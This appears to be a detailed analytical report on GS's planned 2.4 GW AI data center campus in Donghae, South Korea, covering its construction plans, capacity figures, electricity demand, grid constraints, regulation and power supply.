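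Even the division of work within the group took time to settle. *GS Engineering & Construction Corp Expected to Win Donghae Data Center Contract* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 1 July the brokerage Hana Securities expected GS E&C to win the Donghae construction work and raised its target price for the shares by 15.6%. The exact scope of GS E&C's role was still undecided in August, 김 reported for iNews24. By November GS was naming its design and construction skills as one of the project's strengths. GS E&C is listed and has to disclose large contracts, so its filings will be a better guide than any of the memoranda to how much of the campus it has firmly agreed to build.

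### Direct current and modular building

GS has not published a detailed design for the campus. Its agreement with LS Electric points to two techniques the companies are considering, direct-current distribution and modular building. So far they have agreed to exchange technical knowledge about both, but neither is confirmed for Donghae.

Direct-current (DC) distribution would change how electricity travels from the edge of the site to the processors. Power stations and the grid supply alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, while chips and batteries use DC, which flows one way. In a conventional data center, the backup power system converts incoming AC to DC to keep its batteries charged, then back to AC. Power supplies near the servers convert it to DC again. Each conversion wastes a few percent of the electricity as heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

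With DC distribution, the operator converts the power to direct current once, near where it enters the building, and then sends it to the servers. This removes some conversions and makes it easier to connect batteries. A higher voltage also reduces the current needed to deliver the same power, which allows thinner copper and produces less heat in the cables. A cabinet of processors that draws 1 MW needs about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, a common level inside today's cabinets, but only 1,250 amperes at 800 volts.

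The main drawback of direct current (DC) is safety equipment. Alternating current falls to zero many times a second, which helps a circuit breaker put out the electric arc that forms when it opens. Direct current doesn't fall to zero, so DC breakers are more complicated and usually more expensive. The technology is also newer at this scale, and fewer suppliers offer it. GS E&C and LS Electric have agreed to respond together to the design requirements of big technology companies, which may determine whether the data center uses DC. NVIDIA has been promoting 800-volt DC for its future systems, but GS has no tenant, so it can't be sure which design its customer will want.

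In modular building, workers assemble power equipment, cooling units or whole server rooms as standard sections in factories while other crews prepare the ground and foundations at the site. Trucks then deliver the sections. Doing both jobs at once saves time, and the owner can add capacity in steps as customers arrive. However, the sections have to be small enough to travel by road, and changes are expensive once a factory has started production. According to w.media, SGC Energy has chosen this method for the first 40 MW in Gunsan and plans to break ground at the end of 2026 and start operating in the first quarter of 2028. The method would suit Donghae, where GS also wants to open in stages.

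### Building times elsewhere

Developers in the United States have built as fast as GS plans to, and in some cases faster. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began work in June 2024 on a campus that OpenAI uses. The first two buildings, with more than 200 MW, had power in the first half of 2025. Crusoe started six more buildings in March 2025 and planned to have the full 1.2 GW ready in mid-2026, about two years after work on the campus began. In New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon had the first buildings of a planned 2.2 GW campus in use by October 2025, roughly a year after construction began on former farmland. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got its first 100,000 processors running in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, but it moved into an existing factory.

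GS has allowed up to 19 months for the first 100 MW and about 37 months for the whole 1.2 GW. This schedule is relaxed by American standards, but Abilene and New Carlisle had major customers from early on (OpenAI and Anthropic respectively), so their developers could order equipment knowing who would use it. Both also had large, flat sites with room for many similar low buildings.

Korean projects have been much smaller and generally slower. The data center that Hyundai Engineering & Construction completed in Yongin, south of Seoul, in October 2025 had a 100 MW grid connection and was the country's largest of its kind at the time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *64MW IT Load and 100MW Power Receiving Capacity Secured*. GS's first block is nominally the same size, and phase one is twelve times as large.

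SK and Amazon's 100 MW center in Ulsan is the closest comparison for the first block. If the partners finish at the end of 2027, construction will have taken about 28 months, nine more than GS plans. KT Cloud's planned 50 MW building in Incheon, with eleven floors above ground and two below, has an even longer schedule. Baxtel lists its construction period as the last quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2030.

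GS's dates are therefore physically possible, but no South Korean developer has built anything this large this quickly. At the Ulsan pace, GS would have to start the remaining 1.1 GW of phase one by about September 2027 to finish it by the end of 2029. At the pace Crusoe planned for its six later buildings in Abilene, GS could start as late as mid-2028. GS first needs land for the last 500 MW, and building permits and grid approval for all 1.1 GW.

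## How large is 2.4 gigawatts, and would the campus be Asia's biggest?

A data center's capacity can mean the power it may draw from the grid, the power its computers use, or the rating of its backup equipment. GS AI Infrastructure has not said which of these its figures measure. Voltgrid News reports that the company's own listing presents 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW as "plan-scale values" without defining them. The directory Data Center Map and most news reports give the two larger figures without that caution.

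### What a capacity figure can mean

Grid intake is the most power that the utility agrees to deliver to the site. It has to cover the computers, the pumps and fans that cool them, and the losses in transformers and cables. The computers' share, called the IT load, is the best guide to how much computing a site can do. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and losses take a quarter as much energy as the computers.

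Backup capacity usually refers to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that power the computers for a few minutes after a power cut, until the generators start. Operators install more UPS capacity than the computers need, so that one broken unit doesn't stop the site. In the most cautious designs they install twice as much as needed, so 2.4 GW of UPS capacity would protect only 1.2 GW of computers.

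At three recent Korean data centers, IT load is between 60% and 64% of grid intake. LG Uplus's 50 MW building in Paju carries about 30 MW of IT load, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Paju AI data center at heart of LG U+'s $3.3 billion order*. In Hanam, also near Seoul, Macquarie Korea Infrastructure Fund, an investor in the building, lists a total capacity of 40 MW and a target IT load of 25.44 MW. The Yongin data center that Hyundai Engineering & Construction finished in 2025 has a 100 MW grid connection and 64 MW of IT load. Part of the rest is spare capacity for the hottest afternoon of the year.

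If GS is counting the same way, 2.4 GW is the grid intake and the computers would use about 1.5 GW (the IT load). Efficient liquid cooling could raise the IT load to around 2 GW. If 2.4 GW were the IT load, GS would need a grid connection of 3.75 to 4 GW at the ratios of the three existing sites. GS more likely means grid intake, since Korean operators commonly quote the larger number, but it could confirm this by specifying in its listing which figure it means.

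### How much electricity the campus would use

A site that drew 2.4 GW every hour of the year would use 2.4 × 8,760 = 21,024 gigawatt-hours, or about 21 TWh. No data center runs that steadily, because customers' demand varies, machines stop for repairs, and operators keep some capacity in reserve.

| Part of the campus | Full load all year | 70% load |
|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | 0.9 TWh | 0.6 TWh |
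| Phase one, 1.2 GW | 10.5 TWh | 7.4 TWh |
| Whole campus, 2.4 GW | 21.0 TWh | 14.7 TWh |

Official forecasts suggest that 70% is a reasonable assumption. The government's 11th Basic Plan for Electricity Supply and Demand, completed in early 2025, projects that data centers will use 30 TWh in 2038, with a peak demand of 6.2 GW, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Electricity Consumption Increased Sixfold in 4 Years*. That is 55% of what they would use if they ran at that peak all year. In August 2026, officials expected the three megaprojects to add about 38 GW of demand and 260 TWh a year, according to 이 (2026), *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다…김성환 “전력은 국가 안보자산”*. Those figures imply 78%, though they include chip factories, which run day and night.

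South Korea consumed 546 TWh of electricity in 2023. The finished campus would add 3.9% to that at full load and 2.7% at 70% load. Even at the lower load, it would use almost twice the 11th plan's 2025 forecast of 8.2 TWh for all the country's data centers, and half of the 30 TWh forecast for 2038. At full load, it would use 70% of the 2038 forecast. These figures assume that 2.4 GW is the campus's total draw from the grid. If it is only the IT load, cooling and electrical losses would add to it, and at a PUE of 1.25 the campus could use as much as 26 TWh a year.

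The 30 TWh forecast is out of date because the government made it before announcing the megaprojects. The 12th plan, which will replace it, is not finished. In August the drafters raised their forecast of peak demand in 2040 to as much as 165 GW, up to 26.8 GW more than they had expected months earlier, according to *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다* (이, 2026). The new peak would be about 60% above the present one, according to *메가 프로젝트 전력 수요 60% 증가… “대형 원전 19기분 더 필요”* (서울신문, 2026). An editorial in the Segye Ilbo gave the corresponding forecast for annual consumption as 847 to 885 TWh. Donghae at full load would use about 2.4% of that.

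On 26 October, the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, hinted while answering questions in the National Assembly that the data center part of the forecast might be cut, according to *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'* (송, 2026). The ministry expects to present the plan between the end of 2026 and early 2027. A lower figure would suggest that the government's energy planners don't expect every announced campus to be built and filled on time.

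### How many processors it could run

Three other Korean projects have a published power figure and processor count, which allow a rough estimate of how many processors the campus could hold. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan*, SK and Amazon plan 60,000 GPUs in their 100 MW center. That is 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Naver's plan for Sejong works out to 2 kilowatts per processor, and the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, with 15,000 processors and 40 MW, works out to 2.7. At these ratios, a 2.4 GW campus would hold about 1.4 million, 1.2 million or 900,000 processors.

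The whole campus could therefore hold roughly a million AI processors. This estimate assumes that all four projects measure capacity in the same way and that GS uses the campus's full capacity for AI processors like those on sale now. Each new generation has tended to draw more power per chip and do far more work with it, so a campus that GS fills around 2030 could hold fewer processors and still do more computing.

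By the same method, the first block would hold between 37,000 and 60,000 processors, more than the 10,000 in the government's 2027 budget proposal and the 15,000 planned for Haenam combined. NVIDIA and four partners plan more than 200,000 GPUs in Israel by 2030, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA, Four Partners Plan 200,000+ GPUs in Israel by 2030* (2026). A full Donghae campus would hold four to seven times as many.

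### The claim to be Asia's largest

In the same short Korea Herald article, the presidential office calls the campus "Asia's largest" and Yonhap calls it "one of Asia's largest". Both describe the campus as it would be when finished, and neither lists rivals. The directory Baxtel also uses the more cautious wording. The Korea Economic Daily calls the campus Asia's largest too, but Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026) attributes that ranking to the newspaper itself.

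The claim as 장 reports it includes the qualifier *danil gijun*, roughly "counted singly", so it compares individual campuses. It leaves out clusters where many companies build near one another, such as the data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor. It also leaves out national totals, including South Korea's target of 18.4 GW by 2035, which is meant to make the country the largest AI hub in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Han (2026), in *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*.

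Even within South Korea, one announced plan is bigger. In February 2025 an investment group called Stock Farm Road presented plans for a campus of up to 3 GW in South Jeolla, the province at the country's southwestern tip, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI data center with up to 3 gigawatts of power envisioned* (2025). Computing's *World’s biggest AI datacentre planned for South Korea* reported that the group expected to spend up to $35 billion, start building that year and finish in 2028. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in South Korea* still listed the project, now named Fir Hills, as "upcoming" in 2026. Donghae is further along because GS has started work, but a ranking of plans has to include both.

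Comparisons with projects elsewhere in Asia are rougher, because developers choose their own measures and many announce only a sum of money. For example, Asia Business Daily's *The World Is Now in a Data Center "War"* gives $1.5 billion for a project by OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, and it is hard to estimate the project's power capacity from that sum. The table uses the headline capacity that the developer or the press gave when each project became public.

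| Campus | Announced capacity | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | First 1 GW began in 2025 |
| Nanto, Japan | 3.1 GW | Still a plan in 2025 |
| Fir Hills, South Korea | 3 GW | Still "upcoming" in 2026 |
| Jamnagar, India | 3 GW | Began in 2025 |
| **Donghae, South Korea** | **2.4 GW** | **First 100 MW began in November 2026** |
| Visakhapatnam, India | 1 GW | Announced in October 2025 |
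| Kulai, Malaysia | 500 MW | Partly open |

The clearest counterexample is the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. OpenAI and G42 are among the companies behind its first gigawatt. Its builders aimed to open the first 200 MW in 2026, while GS expects to finish 100 MW in 2028. In Jamnagar, in the western Indian state of Gujarat, the conglomerate Reliance Industries started work in 2025 and planned to open about 120 MW in the second half of 2026. The 3 GW figure for Jamnagar comes from press reports, and Reliance itself has tended to mention gigawatts without giving an exact number.

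Chinese campuses are the hardest to compare because officials and telecommunications companies there often count "standard racks", cabinets of 2.5 kilowatts each, instead of grid connections. A campus would need 960,000 of these racks to reach 2.4 GW. Industry lists usually put China Telecom's campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's best-known, at about 150 MW. Larger Chinese totals tend to cover clusters shared by several companies, which the *danil gijun* qualifier excludes. A Chinese company could still be developing a larger single campus whose power capacity it hasn't published.

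Among planned campuses, Donghae ranks about fifth in Asia by announced capacity. It ranks about fourth, behind Nanto, Fir Hills and Jamnagar, if the Gulf is left out, which many Koreans would not think of when they say "Asia". Several of these projects may never be finished, and neither may the second half of Donghae.

Donghae's rank among campuses under construction depends on how much of it is counted. If the groundbreaking counts as the start of construction for all 1.2 GW of phase one, Donghae is slightly ahead of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. If only the 100 MW with a building permit counts, Donghae is far behind Abu Dhabi and no bigger than SK and Amazon's site in Ulsan. The permit is the better test because GS has not yet named the land for 500 MW of phase one.

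Donghae has nothing in operation, so every working data center in Asia exceeds it in operating capacity, including the 100 MW site in Yongin, South Korea. Naver's Sejong site, which Han describes as the country's largest hyperscale data center (one built for very large-scale computing), is due to have only 55 MW of AI capacity in 2027.

The world's largest operating AI data center in September 2026 was Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If GS's figures are grid intake, phase one would have an IT load of 0.7 to 1 GW, making the campus roughly as large in 2029 as Colossus 2 was in 2026. The first block, with perhaps 64 MW for its computers, would be about a fifteenth the size of Colossus 2.

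A ranking for 2030 also depends on what other developers build. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that data centers' electricity demand will quadruple by 2035, with much of the growth in the United States and Europe. Developers in Asia still have time to announce larger sites before GS finishes.

Yonhap's "one of Asia's largest" accurately describes the plan. The presidential office's version is wrong if it covers all announced campuses in Asia, even excluding the Gulf. Donghae may, however, have the largest planned capacity of any single campus in East Asia where construction has begun and a power figure has been published.

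## Why was Donghae chosen?

GS chose Donghae largely for its electricity. Korea Pro reported that GS cited the region's abundant power generation as a reason for choosing the site. The group already owns a coal-fired power station in the city. Power plants on this coast can produce several gigawatts more than the transmission lines to Seoul can carry, while developers around Seoul struggle to get grid connections.

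### Power plants on the coast, users around Seoul

The capital region accounts for 40% of South Korea's electricity demand but generates only about half of what it uses, according to the S&P Global analysis *Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift* (Won, 2026). The business newspaper Etoday puts the self-generated share at 64.8%. At 2023 national consumption levels, the rest of the country would have to send the region an average of 9 to 12 GW to cover the shortfall.

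Large coal and nuclear plants need seawater for cooling, and the coal plants need ports, so South Korea built them by the sea. The eight reactors at the Hanul site in Uljin, down the coast from Donghae, have a capacity of 8.7 GW. Four large coal plants in Gangneung, Donghae and Samcheok add about 7.4 GW, including GS Donghae Electric Power's 1.2 GW. Smaller plants bring the coast's total to around 18 GW.

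The lines across the mountains can safely carry only about 11 GW. This limit, called a transmission constraint, forces the region's power plants to run below capacity. The reactors run first because their fuel is cheap and their output is hard to vary. When all eight are running, the lines have room for little more than 2 GW from the coal plants. Towns and cement works on the coast use some of the rest, but most of the coal capacity can't be used. In the spring of 2024, several of the coal plants stood idle for weeks.

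The 11 GW limit is partly a safety rule. Grid operators keep lines below their physical maximum so that other routes can take the load if a storm or fire disables one. Donghae's lawmaker, Lee Chul-gyu, introduced a bill on 3 September that would require regular reviews of these operating standards, Newspim reported. Looser standards could let existing lines carry some more power, but they would leave the grid less protected against a blackout.

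### The delayed line to the capital

The permanent solution is a 500-kilovolt high-voltage direct current (HVDC) line from the east coast to the capital region. A converter station at one end changes alternating current to direct current, and a station at the other end changes it back. The operator can set exactly how much power flows, and the line loses less energy over a long distance than an alternating-current line. KEPCO, the state-controlled utility that owns the grid, designed the line to carry 8 GW. 서울신문's *동해안~ 수도권 ‘4.6조원 전력길’ 마지막 관문서 막히나* (2026) puts its cost at 4.6 trillion won.

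KEPCO has had to negotiate with 79 villages along the route, according to Edaily, and met fierce opposition in many of them. The hardest dispute is at the Seoul end, where half of the 8 GW is to pass through a new converter station at the Dong-Seoul substation in Hanam, a city on Seoul's eastern edge. KEPCO has had the substation since 1979. It began planning the converter station in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019, but residents of the nearby Gamil apartment district objected to the electromagnetic fields, noise, heat and fire risk.

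Residents' representatives accepted a compromise in November 2026 (김, 2026, *2년째 멈춘 동서울변환소 증설 시동…17차례 협의 끝 합의안 마련*). It would have let construction and safety checks proceed at the same time. KEPCO and the climate and energy ministry also promised to put the equipment indoors, bury all 35 kilometers of line and let residents monitor the finished station. Herald Business reported on 8 December, ten days after the Donghae groundbreaking, that residents had then voted the deal down, with 57.3% against on a turnout of 60.7%.

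The government says it will proceed anyway, using a special law on the national power grid. Once the minister approves the plan for a line covered by the law, the project counts as having all its permits, so a city can no longer block it by withholding them. Opponents could still slow the work with lawsuits or protests.

The ministry gave no new completion date after the vote. A large converter station usually takes two to three years to build and test, so approval in early 2027 would probably mean completion in 2029 or later. The other 4 GW goes through a separate station in Gapyeong, northeast of Seoul, and could arrive earlier. KEPCO is still placing orders for the route. 메트로신문 reported in June that the manufacturer Taihan Cable had won work on it (*대한전선, 국가 전력망 사업 수주…"HVDC 경쟁력 입증*, 2026).

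KEPCO's record is a reason to expect further delay. Of 104 major grid projects in four successive national plans, it finished 19 on time, according to Etoday, and 283 of its line and substation projects are now behind schedule. Complaints from residents are the most common cause of transmission line delays. One west coast line, from Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong, opened in December 2024, 21 years after the project began.

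### How a user beside the plants relieves the constraint

A data center's effect on the grid depends on which side of the full transmission lines it is on. The table compares two locations for phase one of the campus, using rounded figures. It assumes that the coast's large plants can produce 16 GW, the coast itself uses 1 GW, the lines carry 11 GW, and phase one draws its full 1.2 GW.

| | No campus | Campus in Donghae | Same campus near Seoul |
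|---|---|---|---|
| Used on the coast | 1 GW | 2.2 GW | 1 GW |
| Sent to the rest of the country | 11 GW | 11 GW | 11 GW |
| Total output of the coast's plants | 12 GW | 13.2 GW | 12 GW |
| Output held back | 4 GW | 2.8 GW | 4 GW |
| Extra generation needed near Seoul | None | None | 1.2 GW |

Power plants on the east coast can generate only as much as the coast uses plus what the transmission lines to Seoul can carry, which leaves some coal plants idle. The Donghae campus adds 1.2 GW of local demand, which those plants can supply without sending any more power over the lines. If the campus were near Seoul, the lines couldn't bring it any more power from the coast, and the grid operator would have to run more expensive gas plants to supply it.

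A data center suits this role because it draws power day and night. A factory that closes on weekends would leave some of the surplus unused. The Honam region in the southwest also has surplus electricity, and Won notes that it produced 32% of the country's renewable power in 2025. But much of Honam's surplus comes from solar panels, so a data center there would need batteries or other power plants at night.

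Building beside the plants also reduces the need for new long-distance lines. According to iNews24, Park Chan-guk, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, said the grid needs about 70 trillion won of further investment by 2038, while KEPCO already owes more than 200 trillion. He added that data center contracts usually last 10 to 20 years but grid equipment lasts 30 to 50, so the public could keep paying for a line after its main customer leaves. Donghae still needs new local connections, but these are much shorter than a line to Seoul.

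A large, steady user can also create a risk for the grid. Data centers protect their machines by switching to batteries when the voltage dips. In July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW did this within moments of a fault on one line. If a 1.2 GW campus in Donghae did the same, the plants' output would suddenly have to go onto lines that are already full. The grid operator would need a way to cut generation within seconds, or rules requiring the campus to stay connected through short faults.

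The surplus may also disappear once the HVDC line is finished. The coast could then send out about 19 GW, more than its large plants can produce today. Two more reactors due at Hanul in the early 2030s would add 2.8 GW, and the lines could still carry nearly all of the output. The campus would then be using power that could otherwise go to Seoul or the planned chip factories in Yongin, so GS could no longer claim to be using electricity that nobody else can reach. The location would still avoid some transmission losses and grid investment. The full campus is due in 2030, possibly only a year or so after the line.

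### What keeps data centers out of the capital region

Data centers have clustered around Seoul because their customers and engineers are there. Edaily reported in July that the region's grid is now so full that it limits new connections. The seven main lines that bring power into the region were congested for 5,751 hours in 2024 (65% of the year) and 4,864 hours in 2025 (56%), according to an analysis by People Power Party lawmaker Na Kyung-won reported in *수도권 '전기길' 1년 중 60% 꽉 막혔다···AI 전력수요에 '송전망 대란' 우려* (신, 2026).

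Park Jong-bae, an electrical engineering professor at Konkuk University, told a forum at the National Assembly that new permits around Seoul were almost impossible in the short term, according to Digital Today. He wants AI data centers to go elsewhere first, and to the capital region after 2030, when it should have more power lines. Another speaker, Cho Dae-geun of the law firm Kim & Chang, said a developer can finish a data center within one or two years of starting work, but a grid expansion can take ten.

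The government has added a regulatory barrier. It ran the grid impact assessment for large electricity users on a trial basis from August 2024. Permanent rules took effect on 16 November 2026, twelve days before the groundbreaking. They raise the pass mark for data centers in the capital region from 70 to 75 points and leave it at 70 elsewhere. The Electronic Times gives the scoring:

| What the reviewers assess | Maximum points |
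|---|---|
| Spare capacity in the local grid | 25 |
| How easily the grid could provide more | 20 |
| The applicant's measures to limit its effect on supply | 10 |
| The area's self-sufficiency in electricity | 10 |
| Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Fit with electricity policy | 10 |
| Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Stability of the project | 5 |

The first three items form the technical part, worth 55 points, and the other five are worth 45. Reviewers can also add or subtract up to 15 points for how the project affects the spread of demand around the country. Smaller bonuses and penalties include a five-point deduction linked to how densely a site uses power.

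Location affects the score far more than the five-point difference in the pass mark. A site near Seoul that gets no points for spare capacity or self-sufficiency can score at most 65 before the adjustment for spreading demand, which could lower its score to 50. A site among Gangwon's power plants should do well on self-sufficiency and gain from the adjustment. It can still lose points if the local substations are full, even though the coast has surplus generation.

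The trial period covered 28 data center cases in the capital region, totaling 1.9 GW, and 64 elsewhere, totaling 7 GW. Almost four fifths of the capacity was already outside the region before the pass mark rose. This weakens the argument that the higher mark was necessary, although many of the projects may never go ahead. The new rules also stop developers from selling or transferring a favorable assessment, which makes it less profitable to apply without intending to build.

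Data center companies object that the rules set a stricter standard for one industry. The objection has some force, since a data center puts the same load on a line as any other round-the-clock user drawing the same power. The government answers that data centers constantly use large amounts of power and have crowded into the areas with the weakest supply. Edaily notes that building them there requires more lines and substations. The 75-point mark also applies to companies that applied before 16 November and were still awaiting a result. Their objection is stronger, because they may have bought land and designed buildings under the old mark.

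Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development* reports that the government's November measures include exemptions and faster approval for AI data centers outside the region. The draft exemption reportedly covers sites of up to 50 MW, which is half the limit officials were considering in September and too low to cover even the first block in Donghae.

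The fast track for very large projects matters more for the rest of phase one. Edaily reports that the government will also waive the non-technical part of the assessment in special zones for AI data centers. Governor Woo wants Gangwon to become one. The waiver would reduce GS's paperwork, but reviewers would still judge whether the grid can carry the load, which is the harder test for a gigawatt campus.

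### Regional electricity prices

South Korea has traditionally charged the same electricity rates everywhere, so a company next to a power plant paid as much as one in Seoul. The government is changing this through two separate reforms, one to the rates users pay KEPCO and the other to what KEPCO pays power plants.

On 26 August, the climate ministry and KEPCO presented a regional rate for industrial users that would lower the price in the south by up to 18 won per kilowatt-hour. They planned to introduce it by the end of 2026, after fixing the exact zones, and Donghae's zone was still unsettled. Data centers would not benefit automatically, because they do not pay the industrial rate. 서 reported that the science ministry, which is responsible for the 18.4 GW target, was not taking part in the talks on the separate price promised to AI data centers.

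At the general rate data centers now pay, electricity for phase one would cost roughly 1.3 trillion won a year at 70% load. A discount of 18 won per kilowatt-hour, if GS could get it, would save about 130 billion won a year, or 10%. That is useful but small compared with the cost of the processors.

The wholesale reform is called locational marginal pricing. Today, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets a single price for the whole mainland. Under locational pricing, each area's price reflects the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity there, given the limits of the transmission lines. When the lines from the east coast are full, an idle coal plant can supply the next unit on the coast cheaply, but the next unit in Seoul has to come from a gas plant. The price falls on the coast and rises in Seoul, which encourages users to move closer to power plants and generators to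 build near users.

The government intended to start regional wholesale prices by the end of 2026, 신 reported in October. Critics call this a stopgap that punishes generators for KEPCO's failure to build power lines. If the wholesale price outside the capital region fell by 10.6 won per kilowatt-hour, 17 private generating companies would lose about 660 billion won a year in revenue, or 39 billion each, according to *지방 전기료 낮추자 민간발전사 '불똥'···매출 6600억 하락 우려* (고, 2026). The government is considering financial support alongside the change, and some in the industry want transitional rules for existing plants, whose owners borrowed assuming a single price.

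The reform would affect GS as both a seller and a buyer of power. If the wholesale price fell by 10.6 won, its Donghae power station would lose about 33 billion won a year running at 30% of capacity, or 110 billion at full output. The actual loss could be smaller because settlement rules adjust what coal plants receive. The campus would save about 78 billion won in phase one if the whole reduction reached its bill. However, KEPCO buys power at the wholesale price and sells it at official rates, so a lower wholesale price would reduce the bill only if those rates also fell or if GS bought directly from a generator.

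Data center tenants often pay for the electricity they use, so a lower price could also benefit the tenant while GS's power station takes the loss. GS would then gain indirectly, because the site would be easier to rent. Whatever happens to prices, the power station could benefit from the campus, because a large customer next door gives the coast's idle plants a chance to run.

### Land, transport and seawater

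Land is another reason for the choice. The Bukpyeong complex has a large plot already set aside for industry, which would be very hard to find near Seoul. That plot covers only the first 700 MW.

Donghae also has an expressway, a direct high-speed train to Seoul that takes about two and a half hours, and a port. The port could be especially useful during construction, because a large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons and is much easier to move by ship than over mountain roads. Transport helps make Donghae a feasible site, but it doesn't explain why GS preferred the city, because Ulsan and other industrial ports offer the same advantage.

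Seawater cooling is only a possibility for now. In such a system, pumps bring cold seawater to a heat exchanger, where it absorbs heat from a separate loop of clean water that cools the servers. The operator then needs less refrigeration and doesn't have to evaporate fresh water. The sea off Gangwon gets deep close to shore, and the deep water stays cold all year. But salt corrodes equipment and marine life clogs the pipes, so the system needs expensive materials and regular cleaning. The benefit is also shrinking because NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin systems to work with cooling water as warm as 45°C, which outdoor air can provide for most of the year in South Korea.

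### Distance from customers and staff

Donghae is about 190 kilometers from Seoul in a straight line, and a cable route is probably 250 to 300 kilometers long. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes 2.5 to 3 milliseconds to go there and back. Network equipment adds a little more delay.

This delay hardly matters for most AI work. A chatbot typically takes a few tenths of a second to begin its answer, which is about a hundred times as long as the delay. The delay matters even less for an AI agent that spends an hour on a programming task. Training a model suits a remote site particularly well, because the processors exchange data mainly with one another and users aren't waiting for each step. But those processors must be close together, because splitting a training run between Donghae and another city would mean sending huge amounts of data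 over the long link.

Some work needs to stay near its users. Stock traders compete over millionths of a second, and banks that write each transaction to two data centers at once usually keep them close together. A robot that must react within a few milliseconds needs a computer in the factory, though a distant data center can handle its training and planning. The Donghae campus could therefore train models for the government's physical AI program but would be poorly suited to controlling the machines.

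The capacity and reliability of the connection may be a bigger problem than the delay. Jang Hye-deok, who heads the Korean branch of the data center company Equinix, argued that a site with enough power and cooling still can't serve as a hub without good connections, according to iNews24. Equinix has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such connections, but the point applies to hopes of exporting computing from Donghae. Most of South Korea's undersea cables land in the south and west, around Busan, Geoje and Taean. Data for foreign customers would first have to cross the country, preferably by two or more separate routes so that one cut cable couldn't isolate the campus.

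At the same seminar, Lee Je-hoon of the Federation of Korean Industries, a business association, presented a study of 97 Korean data centers and called for separate policies for centers that train models and centers that answer users' requests. Under such a policy, Donghae would suit training and large jobs that can wait. It could also answer ordinary requests, but customers who need several connected sites near Seoul would have less reason to move there.

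Donghae's distance from Seoul is a bigger problem for staffing than for moving data. The city has fewer than 90,000 people, and most of the country's experienced data center engineers live around Seoul. GS can run much of the software from elsewhere, but it needs technicians on site at all hours to replace failed parts and maintain the power and cooling systems. It will have to train local people, possibly with the province's universities, or pay specialists enough to relocate. The American sites in Abilene and New Carlisle show that big AI companies will accept a site far from their headquarters if it has enough power. Whether they will accept Donghae depends on how soon GS can deliver that power.

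## Where will the electricity come from?

When GS broke ground on 28 November, it had a power permit for the first 100 MW of the campus but had not named a supplier for any of it, Voltgrid News reported. GS needs a seller that Korean law allows to supply it, and cables and transformers that can carry the power to its plot. Generating capacity is not the main problem, because the east coast has idle power plants.

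### Supply for each stage

In early September, 이 (2026) wrote in *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* that electricity was emerging as the project's central problem. According to 이, Gangwon Province wants to supply the campus in steps through two substations, Donghae and Bukpyeong.

| Part of the campus | Approved | Supply contract | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | Grid impact assessment and power permit | None announced | Supply through the two substations |
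| Rest of phase one, 1.1 GW | Nothing reported | None announced | More supply through the two substations, possibly with a direct contract with a nearby plant |
| Phase two, 1.2 GW | Nothing reported | None announced | No source named |

The permit for the first block means officials accept that the grid can take the load. A supply contract would give stronger assurance, because it would require the seller to deliver a stated amount of power from a stated date.

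The first block should be fairly easy to connect. Under KEPCO's standard terms, customers that need 10 to 400 MW connect at 154 kilovolts, the voltage of the lines that feed cities and industrial complexes. Larger customers connect at 345 kilovolts or more. One underground 154-kilovolt circuit can carry roughly 300 MW, so GS could supply the first block with one circuit and keep a second as a spare.

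Phase one would need three times the power allowed on a 154-kilovolt connection. KEPCO could give the campus a 345-kilovolt connection or split the load among several smaller connections. Using two substations would suit the second approach and could keep part of the campus running if one failed. KEPCO would probably still have to install more large transformers and possibly build a new substation.

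GS wants the remaining 1.1 GW of phase one by the end of 2029, three years after the groundbreaking. ZDNet Korea reported in August that 30 of the 54 transmission and substation projects in the government's 11th electricity plan are likely to be late. Grid delays are therefore a bigger threat to the 2029 date than delays in constructing the buildings.

GS also plans an underground power line, which it rerouted after residents objected. Underground cables cost several times as much as overhead lines and take longer to repair, because crews have to find the fault and dig down to it. Data center operators therefore usually want a second cable on a separate route. The line's capacity is the most useful detail GS could publish about it. A line for 100 MW would serve only the first block, and GS would have to dig again for the rest. If GS lays larger cables or empty ducts now, it will have spent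 money on the later stages before it has permits for them.

### KEPCO's agreement and the October inspection

On 9 September, Governor Woo Sang-ho and KEPCO's president, Kim Dong-cheol, signed a memorandum of understanding on electricity for AI data centers in Gangwon. According to *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026), the province and KEPCO agreed to cooperate on power equipment for data centers, the national backbone grid, permits and public acceptance. They will also set up a working-level council. KEPCO said it would expand the grid "proactively" so that people can use electricity near where plants generate it.

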